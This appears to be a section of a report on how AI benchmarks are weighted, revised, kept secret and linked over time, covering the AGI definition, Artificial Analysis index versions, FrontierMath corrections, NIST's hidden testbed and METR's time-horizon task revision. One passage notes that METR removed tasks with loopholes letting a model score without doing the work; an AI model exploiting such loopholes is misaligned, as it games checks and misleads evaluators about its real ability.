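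The choice of domains was part of that adaptation. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist McGrew listed 16 broad human abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. McGrew's list has one entry for long-term storage and retrieval, but the AGI definition splits this into two domains worth 10% each. Merging them to make nine equally weighted domains would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

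Equal weights also let a high score in one ability make up for a zero in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage still gets nine points for the pair, and doubts that a system unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0% under a geometric mean, which is zero if any domain score is zero.

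No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 does at least as well in every domain. But GPT-5's total could be anything from 0%, if all the weight were on memory storage, to 100%, if it were all on mathematics. So it is hard to see how GPT-5's 57% could measure the remaining distance to AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it does.

The AGI definition and the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues also differ on which human abilities are worth measuring in machines. The preprint gives working memory and processing speed as examples of concepts that aren't very informative about AI systems, but those two make up a fifth of the score in the AGI definition.

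### Gaps along the difficulty axis

Instead of naming abilities, an evaluator can fix how a benchmark's items should be spread from easy to hard. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place each item at a difficulty $z$ between 0 and 1. If $s_M(z)$ is model $M$'s success rate at that difficulty, the benchmark score is

$$S_B(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_M(z_i)$$

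The score therefore depends on where the makers happened to put their items. Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch between a benchmark and a target distribution as the average distance the items would have to move along the axis to match the target. Suppose one model's lead over another rises steadily from 0 on the easiest items to 50 points on the hardest. A mismatch of 0.10 can then change its average lead by up to 5 points. Ten of 25 popular benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10 from an even spread.

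Sun and colleagues also look for stretches of the difficulty axis that contain no items. If a benchmark has items at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a model that improves from 20% to 80% only on problems with difficulties between 0.35 and 0.65 will get the same score as before. They prove that an improvement no wider than the largest gap can go undetected however often the evaluator repeats the test. This is a worst case, since real improvements may well extend beyond the gap.

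Their remedy, BenchFill, rewrites existing items to give them the missing difficulties. Adding three items to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Evaluators would still have to look at those items separately, because in a benchmark of 500 items, a 60-point improvement on three added ones raises the overall score by less than 0.4 points.

The even spread is a default for evaluators who don't know which difficulties matter. It is the safest choice if two models could differ anywhere on the axis, but the firm knows something about its work and should use that instead. The axis isn't permanent either. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with item response theory from the results of chosen models, 12 of them for the benchmarks that don't involve agents, and other models might order the items differently. Two items with the same difficulty can also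 represent completely different work, so a benchmark can cover the whole axis without containing any e-mails.

### Do fixed abilities carry over to new tasks?

All of these schemes assume that a model's results on some items help predict its results on others with similar demands. If a few abilities account for most of a model's results, researchers should be able to find them by checking which scores rise and fall together. Burnell and colleagues found three abilities in 2023, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in 2024, and Maimon and colleagues found eight abilities in 2026, but each study used different models, tests and methods.

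*ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026), by the ADeLe Team, the group behind the demand scales, takes this as a reason to define abilities in advance. It argues that a statistical search won't find an ability that all current models share or all lack, because the ability produces no differences between them. If only some of next year's models have it, it will suddenly appear in the results. This is a sound explanation of why the statistics can miss an ability, but a list written in advance can miss one too.

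*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure something separate from general test-taking ability. Zhu uses a leaderboard's results on 12 benchmarks, four of which are economic, including GDPval (professional work) and Terminal-Bench. The main tests use the 96 model configurations, out of 421, that had results on all 12 benchmarks. Each configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting.

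In the structural test, Zhu found no group of economic benchmarks that had something in common beyond what they shared with all the others. Scores on all 12 benchmarks rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the rule Zhu had chosen in advance identified one factor. The scores moved together partly because newer models do better at everything. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common, and about 60% after an adjustment for release date.

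For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 3.7% of the scores' variance (95% interval 1.9% to 5.5%). Three factors predicted better with the linear methods, which fitted best, but one factor predicted better with methods based on decision trees. The linear methods also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better with three factors, so the extra information isn't specifically about economic work.

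Together the tests suggest that results carry over well between these benchmarks, and that a single number leaves out a modest amount of useful information. The tests don't identify which abilities to put on a permanent list. The evidence for prediction is limited, because several configurations can come from the same model, and the three other economic benchmarks were always available when predicting the hidden one. Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been a stronger test.

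### The remaining choices

| What the evaluator fixes | What may change | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 18 demand scales | Items and benchmarks | Rubrics, annotating model, method of fitting the curves |
| Ten domains of the AGI definition | Questions within each domain | Domains, weights, standard for passing |
| Spread of items over difficulty | The items | Target distribution, models used to estimate difficulty |

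The choice of rubrics may matter less for prediction than expected. The preprint by Zhou and colleagues reports that six of the scales predict success about as well as the full set, but the *Nature* version says that no subset and no rival classification predicted nearly as well. The ADeLe Team has since written that the initial choice is "not that relevant" as long as evaluators build predictive models on top of it. If very different lists can predict well, good predictions are weak evidence that any one list describes the abilities that models really have.

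Replacing the annotating model could distort a trend in measured ability. Suppose a new annotator rates every item half a level higher than GPT-4o did. A model that scored 4.3 for an ability would then score 4.8, even though it hadn't changed. Leaked anchors similarly raise the scores of every new model on a linked scale. Evaluators can avoid this by re-rating the old items with the new annotator, or by using an annotator they can keep, such as an open-weight model. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, almost as high as GPT-4o's.

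The method of fitting the curves matters most for the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume that success is zero, and give it half of the total weight. The battery has few good items at level 5 and none rated higher, and the best models still solve a fair share of the level 5 items. Ability scores above 5 are therefore extrapolated and depend partly on the artificial point. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10 that would leave the existing levels unchanged.

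None of the three schemes provides the firm with $Q$. The firm could have an annotator rate a random sample of its customers' e-mails and use a model's past results to predict how many the model would answer well. To check the prediction, the firm would still have to run the model on some of the e-mails and mark the replies.

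## How have evaluation suites handled the trade-off?

When maintainers change an evaluation suite, they have to decide what to keep and what to do with earlier scores. HELM's maintainers, for instance, kept the name but changed the datasets. The table compares other maintainers' strategies.

| Strategy | What stays the same | What changes | What becomes of old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder successor (SuperGLUE, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, ARC-AGI-2 and 3) | The general subject, sometimes the format | Most or all items | They remain valid for the old set, with no conversion to the new one |
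| Versioned composite (Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Open LLM Leaderboard) | The name and the 0–100 scale | Benchmarks, weights and graders | New scores replace them for models that the maintainers retest |
| Rolling replacement (LiveBench) | The kinds of question and their sources | A share of the items at each update | They belong to a dated release |
| Dated items (LiveCodeBench) | The source of the items | The period from which the items come | The maintainers can recalculate them for any period they have tested |
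| Growing pool (Lifelong-CIFAR10, Lifelong-ImageNet) | All the old items | New items join them | The maintainers update them, mostly by prediction |
| Items written against current models (Dynabench) | The task and the writing procedure | The model that writers try to fool | They belong to one round of writing |
| Correction (FrontierMath version 2) | The subject and the sound items | Faulty items | The old version stays available, and the maintainers retest some models |
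| Hidden tests (ARC Prize, NIST) | The items, for as long as they stay secret | Nothing, until the maintainers add tasks | They remain comparable if the testing conditions do too |

Maintainers often combine revisions with hidden tests. The Artificial Analysis index is a versioned composite that includes many hidden tests, and FrontierMath's problems were mostly secret both before and after its correction.

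### Starting again with a harder set

Models overtook the estimate of human performance on GLUE, a 2018 set of English-language tasks, about a year after its release. GLUE's makers then introduced SuperGLUE, which kept the two hardest tasks and added others from an open call for proposals. A system based on BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored nearly 20 points below people on the new set. Less than two years later, models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE too.

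The two shared tasks are poor anchors for converting scores on all the others, because SuperGLUE changed the format of one and both were chosen for being hard. A GLUE score still means what it meant in 2018, but it doesn't show what the same model would have scored on SuperGLUE.

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors, had a similar history. In 2022, researchers picked out the 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard. When the same paper's researchers asked models to reason step by step before answering, the best model beat the average rater on 17 of the 23, which showed that much of the apparent difficulty had come from the prompt. In 2025, when leading models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced each one with a harder task that calls for similar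 reasoning. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% on the new set, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Because each new task has a counterpart in the old set, an evaluator could at least try to link the two sets one skill at a time.

ARC Prize kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 for ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same type, with coloured grids and a rule to discover. It dropped that format for ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games. After releasing ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, ARC Prize went on testing new models on ARC-AGI-1 too, so many models have both scores. Not all of these pairs are useful for linking the two scales. OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores show that the second set was much harder, but a score so close to zero makes it hard to tell how much harder. If a new set is hard enough to last, every model available at its launch will probably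 score too low to show how much harder it is than the old one.

### A composite index with many versions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one number, its Intelligence Index. It lists the changes to the index since version 1.0 in January 2024. One version lasted a single day, from August 5 to August 6, 2025, and four new versions came out in September 2026.

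Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released in January 2026, replaced MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench with tests closer to paid work. The top models then scored 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The leading score was 60 in June, 63 in August, 53 in September and 58 in late October. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts it at 65 in November. Without version labels, these scores would suggest that the best models got much worse at the end of the summer.

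The drop came from two revisions. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which changed the weights, added AA-Briefcase (long office projects) and GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents), and removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated it. Version 4.3, released within days of 4.2, replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also replaced a test of banking customer service with AutomationBench-AA, in which agents carry out tasks across simulated business software.

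GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 53 on version 4.3. A drop like this is expected when hard tests replace easy ones. If a model scores 95% on one test and 33% on another, moving a tenth of the index's weight from the first to the second lowers its score by 6.2 points.

Artificial Analysis also rescored older models, which shows how the revisions affected the scores of models that hadn't changed. The version 4.1 figures below come from its announcement of that version in June and a post in July.

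| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum effort) | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (maximum effort) | 51 | 38 | −13 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | −16 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the weaker models lost more points. Subtracting 12 points from every old score would give the correct new score for Sol but would put MiMo at 30 instead of 26. The gap between the first and last models grew from 18 to 24 points, although neither model got better or worse. Four models are enough to rule out a constant correction, but too few to establish a reliable formula.

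### A revision soon after a surprising result

Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 61 on version 4.1.1. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relays the company's first assessment that Astra performed about as well as Sol on the index at 2.5 times the price per token. Astra led Sol by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 on version 4.3.

The published results account for about half of Astra's 6-point lead. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Sol scored 39.9%, which adds 1.9 points to the lead at a weight of 10%. GDP.pdf, where Astra led by 33.2% to 28.2%, adds 0.5 at the same weight. On AA-Briefcase, Astra was about 85 points ahead in Elo, a rating system in which models gain points by winning head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts an Elo rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so 85 points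 are worth 0.0425, or about 0.6 index points at a weight of 15%. The other half of the lead must come from AutomationBench-AA and the tests that stayed.

So whether Astra was a clear improvement on Sol depended on the choice of tests, and Artificial Analysis already knew how Astra did on the old ones when it made that choice. It gave reasons for the revision that were unrelated to Astra. It had been building parts of version 5 for months, and had held back updates to keep the index stable through several big launches. But a maintainer who is free to decide when to revise can, even without meaning to, be quicker to revise when a result looks wrong. Announcing a schedule in advance would remove that doubt about the timing.

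### What version 5 changed

Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its index on October 27, 2026. It added a coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, and a set of scientific tasks, Terminal-Bench-Science. It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a revised selection of 1,000 questions. Of the ten scored components in version 4.1, released in June, version 5 revised five and dropped the other five. The five it revised had made up 46% of the old index.

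This time the models' scores moved in different directions. Astra rose from 53 to 57. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored at least 42 on version 4.3, since it ranked above a model with that score. It scored 32 on version 5, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, counting as open-weight a model whose developer hadn't yet released its weights.

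Version 5 changed the secrecy, the difficulty and the kind of work all at once, so the overall scores can't separate their effects. IT之家 attributes the wider gap to the move to private tests, which it says removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions. That may be part of the reason, but the two tests it singles out for the largest gaps are not private: HLE-Diamond, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 68%, and Terminal-Bench-Science, where Kimi scored 34% and Astra 63%.

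Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, to track capability over time on one continuous scale. It covers major language models since November 2022, and IT之家 reports that its design draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June the company had still described the Intelligence Index as a measure of both current models and AI progress. It can now change the Intelligence Index's tasks whenever people's use of AI changes, while the Progress Index is meant to keep the scale. The Progress Index still depends on links between tests, and so has the weaknesses of any such link.

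### Graders expire too

Several of the benchmarks in the index use a language model to grade open-ended answers, and developers withdraw those models as well. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace two graders because Google was retiring them. In August, it moved three benchmarks to a new grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, and updated another benchmark's tasks and grading. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Even if a benchmark's questions stay the same for years, its scoring scale can therefore shift once nobody can run the original grader.

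Changing a grader takes less work than changing the questions, because evaluators who have saved the models' answers can grade them again. Artificial Analysis did this for every model in November, when CritPt, a set of physics problems, improved its grading.

Another difficulty with head-to-head comparisons is that a model's rating can change when other models are added, as HELM's win rates did. Artificial Analysis handles this by freezing a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index on the day it adds the model. It also fixes the rating of one reference model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, at 1,000. The scale is capped at 2,500, so gains beyond that wouldn't count, and the company says it may change these reference values as models improve.

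### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, started the Open LLM Leaderboard for open-weight models in 2023. Its first version eventually used six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six, saying that they had become too easy for current models, that some models showed signs of contamination, and that some of the benchmarks contained errors.

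The new version also changed how scores counted. Hugging Face rescaled each result so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

A model with 40% accuracy on GPQA, where each question has four options and guessing gets 25%, receives 20 points. The same accuracy on MMLU-Pro, where guessing usually gets 10%, receives 33 points. Under the old rule both scores would have been 40, so a model's score would have changed even on a benchmark that had stayed in the suite.

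Hugging Face archived the results from the first version of its leaderboard and retested models for the second. It closed the leaderboard in March 2025. Its maintainers wrote that the benchmarks were becoming obsolete as models changed, and that a ranking based on them could encourage developers to pursue improvements that no longer mattered. Retiring a suite keeps it from misleading people about new models, but it also ends the series of results. The archived results are still useful, and the researchers who tested fixed parameter calibration on 395 models used some of them.

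### Replacing questions on a schedule

LiveBench launched in 2024 with a plan to avoid occasional large breaks by replacing about a sixth of its questions every month, so that the whole set would turn over in about six months. Many questions draw on recent material, such as mathematics competitions, news articles and new research papers, and LiveBench delays publishing the newest ones. A program can check every answer, so scoring doesn't depend on a grading model that might become unavailable.

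At that rate, neighbouring monthly releases share five-sixths of their questions, which is more than enough to link them. The January and July releases share none, so they can only be compared through the months in between. If models have trained on the older questions by the time those questions are used to link releases, the resulting error carries forward each month. Retesting every model avoids this. Over a year of monthly updates, it takes the equivalent of two full runs per model, because each update replaces a sixth of the questions. Models that developers have withdrawn can't be retested, so they drop out.

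The planned pace was hard to keep up. After releases in June, July and August 2024, the next two came in November 2024 and April 2025. A rolling benchmark becomes a fixed one if its maintainers stop writing questions.

LiveCodeBench takes an approach that requires less work. It collects programming problems from three contest websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records when each one appeared, so none ever has to be removed. To compare two models, an evaluator uses only the problems that appeared after both models' training data ended. When LiveCodeBench tested an early DeepSeek model, its success rate fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after the model's release, which is the pattern contamination would produce.

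The pool grew from 400 problems in the first release to 1,055 in the sixth, which runs to April 2025. But the newest models, which people most want to compare, can only be tested on the newest problems. The sixth release added 175. For a model that solves half of them, the 95% interval is about 7 points either way, compared with 3 points if the full pool could be used.

Adding new items also doesn't help once models have mastered that kind of task. Artificial Analysis removed LiveCodeBench from its index in January 2026 and has since stopped reporting it. New contest problems differ from the work of changing a large existing program in the same way the old ones did.

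FrontierMath Erdős, a newer benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of problems from the list of open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved when the benchmark launched. Epoch lets a model try each problem once and stops it after 72 hours or $300 in costs. A model can't have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem, and Epoch notes that no model it had tested by October 29, 2026 had training data recent enough to contain any of the 17 solutions found since launch. But once a problem is solved, later models may have read the solution, so the benchmark is better for showing what models have achieved than for comparing models from different years.

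### Pools that only grow

If old items are removed only because there are too many to run, the test becomes narrower than it needs to be. In *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) propose keeping every item. They built two "lifelong" benchmarks for image classifiers, Lifelong-CIFAR10 with 1.69 million images and Lifelong-ImageNet with 1.98 million. Full evaluation would mean running every new model on every item and every old model on every new item, which would soon require too much computation. They estimate that evaluating their own models, about 31,000 on the first benchmark and 167 on the second, would take 180 days on one GPU.

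Their method, Sort & Search, starts from a table of which old models classified which images correctly. It sorts the images from easiest to hardest by counting how many models got each one right. A new model then classifies a few images spaced evenly along this order. Suppose it classifies ten and the results, from easy to hard, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. The method looks for the cut-off that best separates right answers from wrong ones. In this example, the cut-off falls after the sixth image, with one wrong answer before it and one right answer after it. The method therefore predicts that the model would get the easiest 60% of the whole pool right and the rest wrong.

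New images go through the same procedure in reverse. A few old models, ranging from weak to strong, classify the new image, and their results determine its place in the order. Total computing time falls from 180 days to 5 hours. With 100 test images, the method predicts individual results wrongly about 15% to 17% of the time. Prabhu and colleagues report accuracy for individual images because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. In their example, a method predicts three successes followed by three failures when the truth is the reverse, so its average is exactly right even though every prediction is wrong.

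The method's weak point, as its developers acknowledge, is that it ranks images in a single order of difficulty. A new type of classifier may succeed on images ranked as hard and fail on ones ranked as easy, and no cut-off along that order would then describe its performance well. The method also depends on old models that anyone can still run, which is usual for image classifiers but unusual for the leading language models.

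A large pool also changes slowly. If evaluators add 10,000 images of a new kind to 1.69 million old ones, the new images make up 0.6% of the score. A model that does 20 points worse on them loses only 0.12 points overall. The scale stays steady partly because the old items far outnumber the new ones, so an evaluator who cares about the new kind of image has to report results on it separately or give it more weight.

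### Questions written to fool a model

On Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, people try to write questions that a current model gets wrong. Other people check that the questions are fair and the answers correct. Once there are enough questions, developers train a better model, and the writers try to find questions that it gets wrong too. Because the questions are written to defeat the target model, the test is hard for that model and gets harder as models improve.

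The platform keeps only its procedure constant, so scores from different rounds aren't comparable. The procedure also biases comparisons between models in the same round. Suppose two models are equally good, and each gets 20% of all possible questions wrong, including 10% that both get wrong. If writers collect a random sample of questions that the first model fails, it will score 0% on them and the second model will score about 50%. The selection of questions for Humanity's Last Exam caused a milder version of this problem.

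Questions that fool a model are also unrepresentative of what people ask. They are good for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate on them can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, where such questions are much less common.

### Correcting FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, dates from 2024. Its three lower tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the organization announced on May 11, 2026, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said people would check the flags before it published new scores.

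The corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives numbers from which readers can calculate the size of the old set.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems (42%). If the errors in these problems had all caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. Some errors were probably less serious, so the real maximum score was higher.

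Errors of this kind lower strong models' scores by more points. In the worst case, a model that can solve 80% of the problems would have scored 46% on version 1, and a model that can solve 40% would have scored 23%. Correcting the errors would raise their scores to 80% and 40%, widening the gap from 23 points to 40 without changing the order. After the actual corrections, scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that relays Epoch's posts.

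Epoch kept version 1 available and retested a selection of notable models on version 2, so those models' scores can be compared across the two versions. The other models have only a version 1 score, and a reader who compares it with a new model's version 2 score will mistake part of the effect of the correction for progress.

Correcting errors is the easiest kind of change to defend, because preserving a trend line is not a good reason to keep wrong answers. It also keeps the task distribution almost the same. But Tier 4 lost 14% of its problems, while the rest lost under 2%. If the removed problems were unusually hard or easy, the corrected set differs slightly in difficulty from the original.

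### What secrecy protects

A hidden test keeps the questions, the answers or both away from developers. ARC Prize uses different degrees of secrecy. Anyone can see the public puzzles. The semi-private ones are unpublished, but ARC Prize has to send them to the servers of companies such as OpenAI to test their models, so it relies on those companies not to keep or use them. For its competitions, ARC Prize uses a fully private set, only on machines without an internet connection. This protects the puzzles better, but it excludes models available only through their developers' servers, which include most of the strongest ones.

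Tests with private questions or answers also make up a growing share of the Artificial Analysis index, rising from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. The stated purpose is to stop developers from gaming the index.

NIST began a programme of this kind in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Its road map (NIST, 2026) describes a "sequestered" testbed, where the test data stay in a closed environment that developers can't look into. Researchers can contribute a suitable dataset and a task, as long as nobody else has access to the dataset. Developers submit models voluntarily, and NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's name, scores and uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for government material that is neither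 secret nor public. The programme can therefore use data that their owners wouldn't publish online.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests, all of which combine images with text.

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
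| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

At launch, NIST had results from one example model. It hopes to eventually cover hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, and plans to add harder tasks to each test as models improve.

With 10,000 trials, NIST can measure a 10% error rate on the genome task to within about 0.6 percentage points. That precision applies only to the genome task, and three tasks are far too few to estimate performance across a wide range of work. NIST advises against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, but says some generalisation may become possible when there are many more of them.

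### What secrecy costs

Most of FrontierMath's problems were secret, so outside mathematicians could not check them for errors, and Epoch did not discover how many errors there were until 2026. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. A developer with such access could in principle gain an advantage that nobody else could detect from the scores.

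FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of version 5, the joint largest weight of any test. Artificial Analysis added it as soon as it came out, and its owner, Cognition, sells a coding agent. The benchmark has 132 tasks from real open-source projects. It uses tests and a language model to assess whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, which is a sensible standard. But it took months of outside use and two audits to expose the flaws in SWE-bench Verified and its successor, and hardly anyone can examine FrontierCode that way because it is private.

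Publishing a small sample helps reviewers detect flawed problems if the maintainers draw it at random. FrontierMath has twelve public problems. If 42% of a set's problems are flawed, twelve random ones have only about a 0.15% chance of all being sound, so competent reviewers would almost certainly notice that something was wrong. They would have no such assurance if the makers had picked the twelve as good illustrations. For tests that must stay completely closed, the maintainers can let an independent auditor see all the problems and publish the error rate.

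Scores can also leak information about secret items. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a model to a hidden test of 120 puzzles, and every version has a true success rate of 50%. If their results were independent, the best would score about 61% by luck. The gain would be smaller in practice because versions of one model tend to solve the same puzzles. Still, a developer who keeps choosing the highest-scoring version is slowly fitting the model to puzzles they have never seen. Maintainers can limit this by restricting attempts or reporting scores less precisely.

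None of these precautions keeps a test relevant when people start using models for different work. Suppose the firm in the earlier example had built a perfect secret test of customers' e-mails before most of its work became coding. A year later, no item has leaked and the scores are comparable with last year's, but the test covers only a tenth of the work. The firm has to add coding tasks, which it can also keep secret.

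## What happened when METR changed its tasks?

METR's time horizon offers a way to change tasks without anchors. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it, rather than by how models perform on it. It should therefore be able to add and remove tasks freely, as long as it times people on the new ones. In January 2026 it revised its task set and published old and new estimates side by side, so readers can check how much the revision changed them.

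### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA consists of small software actions that take people up to about a minute. HCAST supplies most of the tasks that take between a minute and 16 hours, and RE-Bench supplies a few long problems in AI research. METR uses "task" for an individual problem, which is closer to what this report calls an item, and groups similar problems into families.

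To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

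A model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a 30-minute task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the chances are 67% and 33%. This is the two-parameter item response model, except that the logarithm of human time replaces the estimated difficulty, and each AI model has a slope instead of each item having a discrimination.

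The time a task takes people only roughly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Two sets of tasks that take people the same time can therefore give the same model different horizons.

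### Versions 1.0 and 1.1

Version 1.1 has 228 tasks. METR added 73, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It changed another 53 by rewriting the task, revising its human time or both, and left the other 102 as they were. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14, so the human times for most of the long tasks are estimates.

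METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness, and some models had been too far behind the leading models of their time to affect the trend.

METR lists estimates from both versions for seven models:

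| Model | Horizon, version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon, version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models stayed in the same order, and every new estimate except the one for the November 2023 GPT-4 fell inside its old confidence interval. But the oldest models' horizons became shorter and the newer models' became longer, which widened the gap between them. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the March 2023 GPT-4's in version 1.0 and 91 times as long in version 1.1. Costa's slope of about 1.2 between the versions also suggests that the gap widened.

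The doubling time since 2023 consequently fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons grow 4.6-fold a year at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. The confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161), but METR points out that they describe how much each estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share many tasks, so the 34-day difference is harder to dismiss as chance than the overlap suggests. The two trends are also based on slightly different groups of models, which may explain some of the change.

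The trend since 2019 hardly changed. Its doubling time was 196 days before and after the revision, although the new points fit a straight line slightly less well. METR combined the new estimates with the version 1.0 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the start of the series couldn't change. The series also covers at least 12 doublings, from a few seconds to several hours, and even the 55% increase in GPT-5's estimate is only about 0.6 of a doubling.

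For the period since 2024, the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 109 days, which is tenfold growth a year, to 89 days. Some readers took the revision as news about AI itself. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, said the most relevant news for people who follow AI was that METR's estimates of progress had become a lot faster. It compared the old doubling time of seven months with growth of about tenfold a year. But the seven months covered the whole period since 2019, and the old tasks had already shown tenfold annual growth since 2024.

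### Separating the tasks from the software

Because METR changed the tasks and the software together, it needed extra runs to tell their effects apart. It tested five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of the five on the new tasks with both. For those three, every combination is available:

| Horizon in minutes | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
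|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

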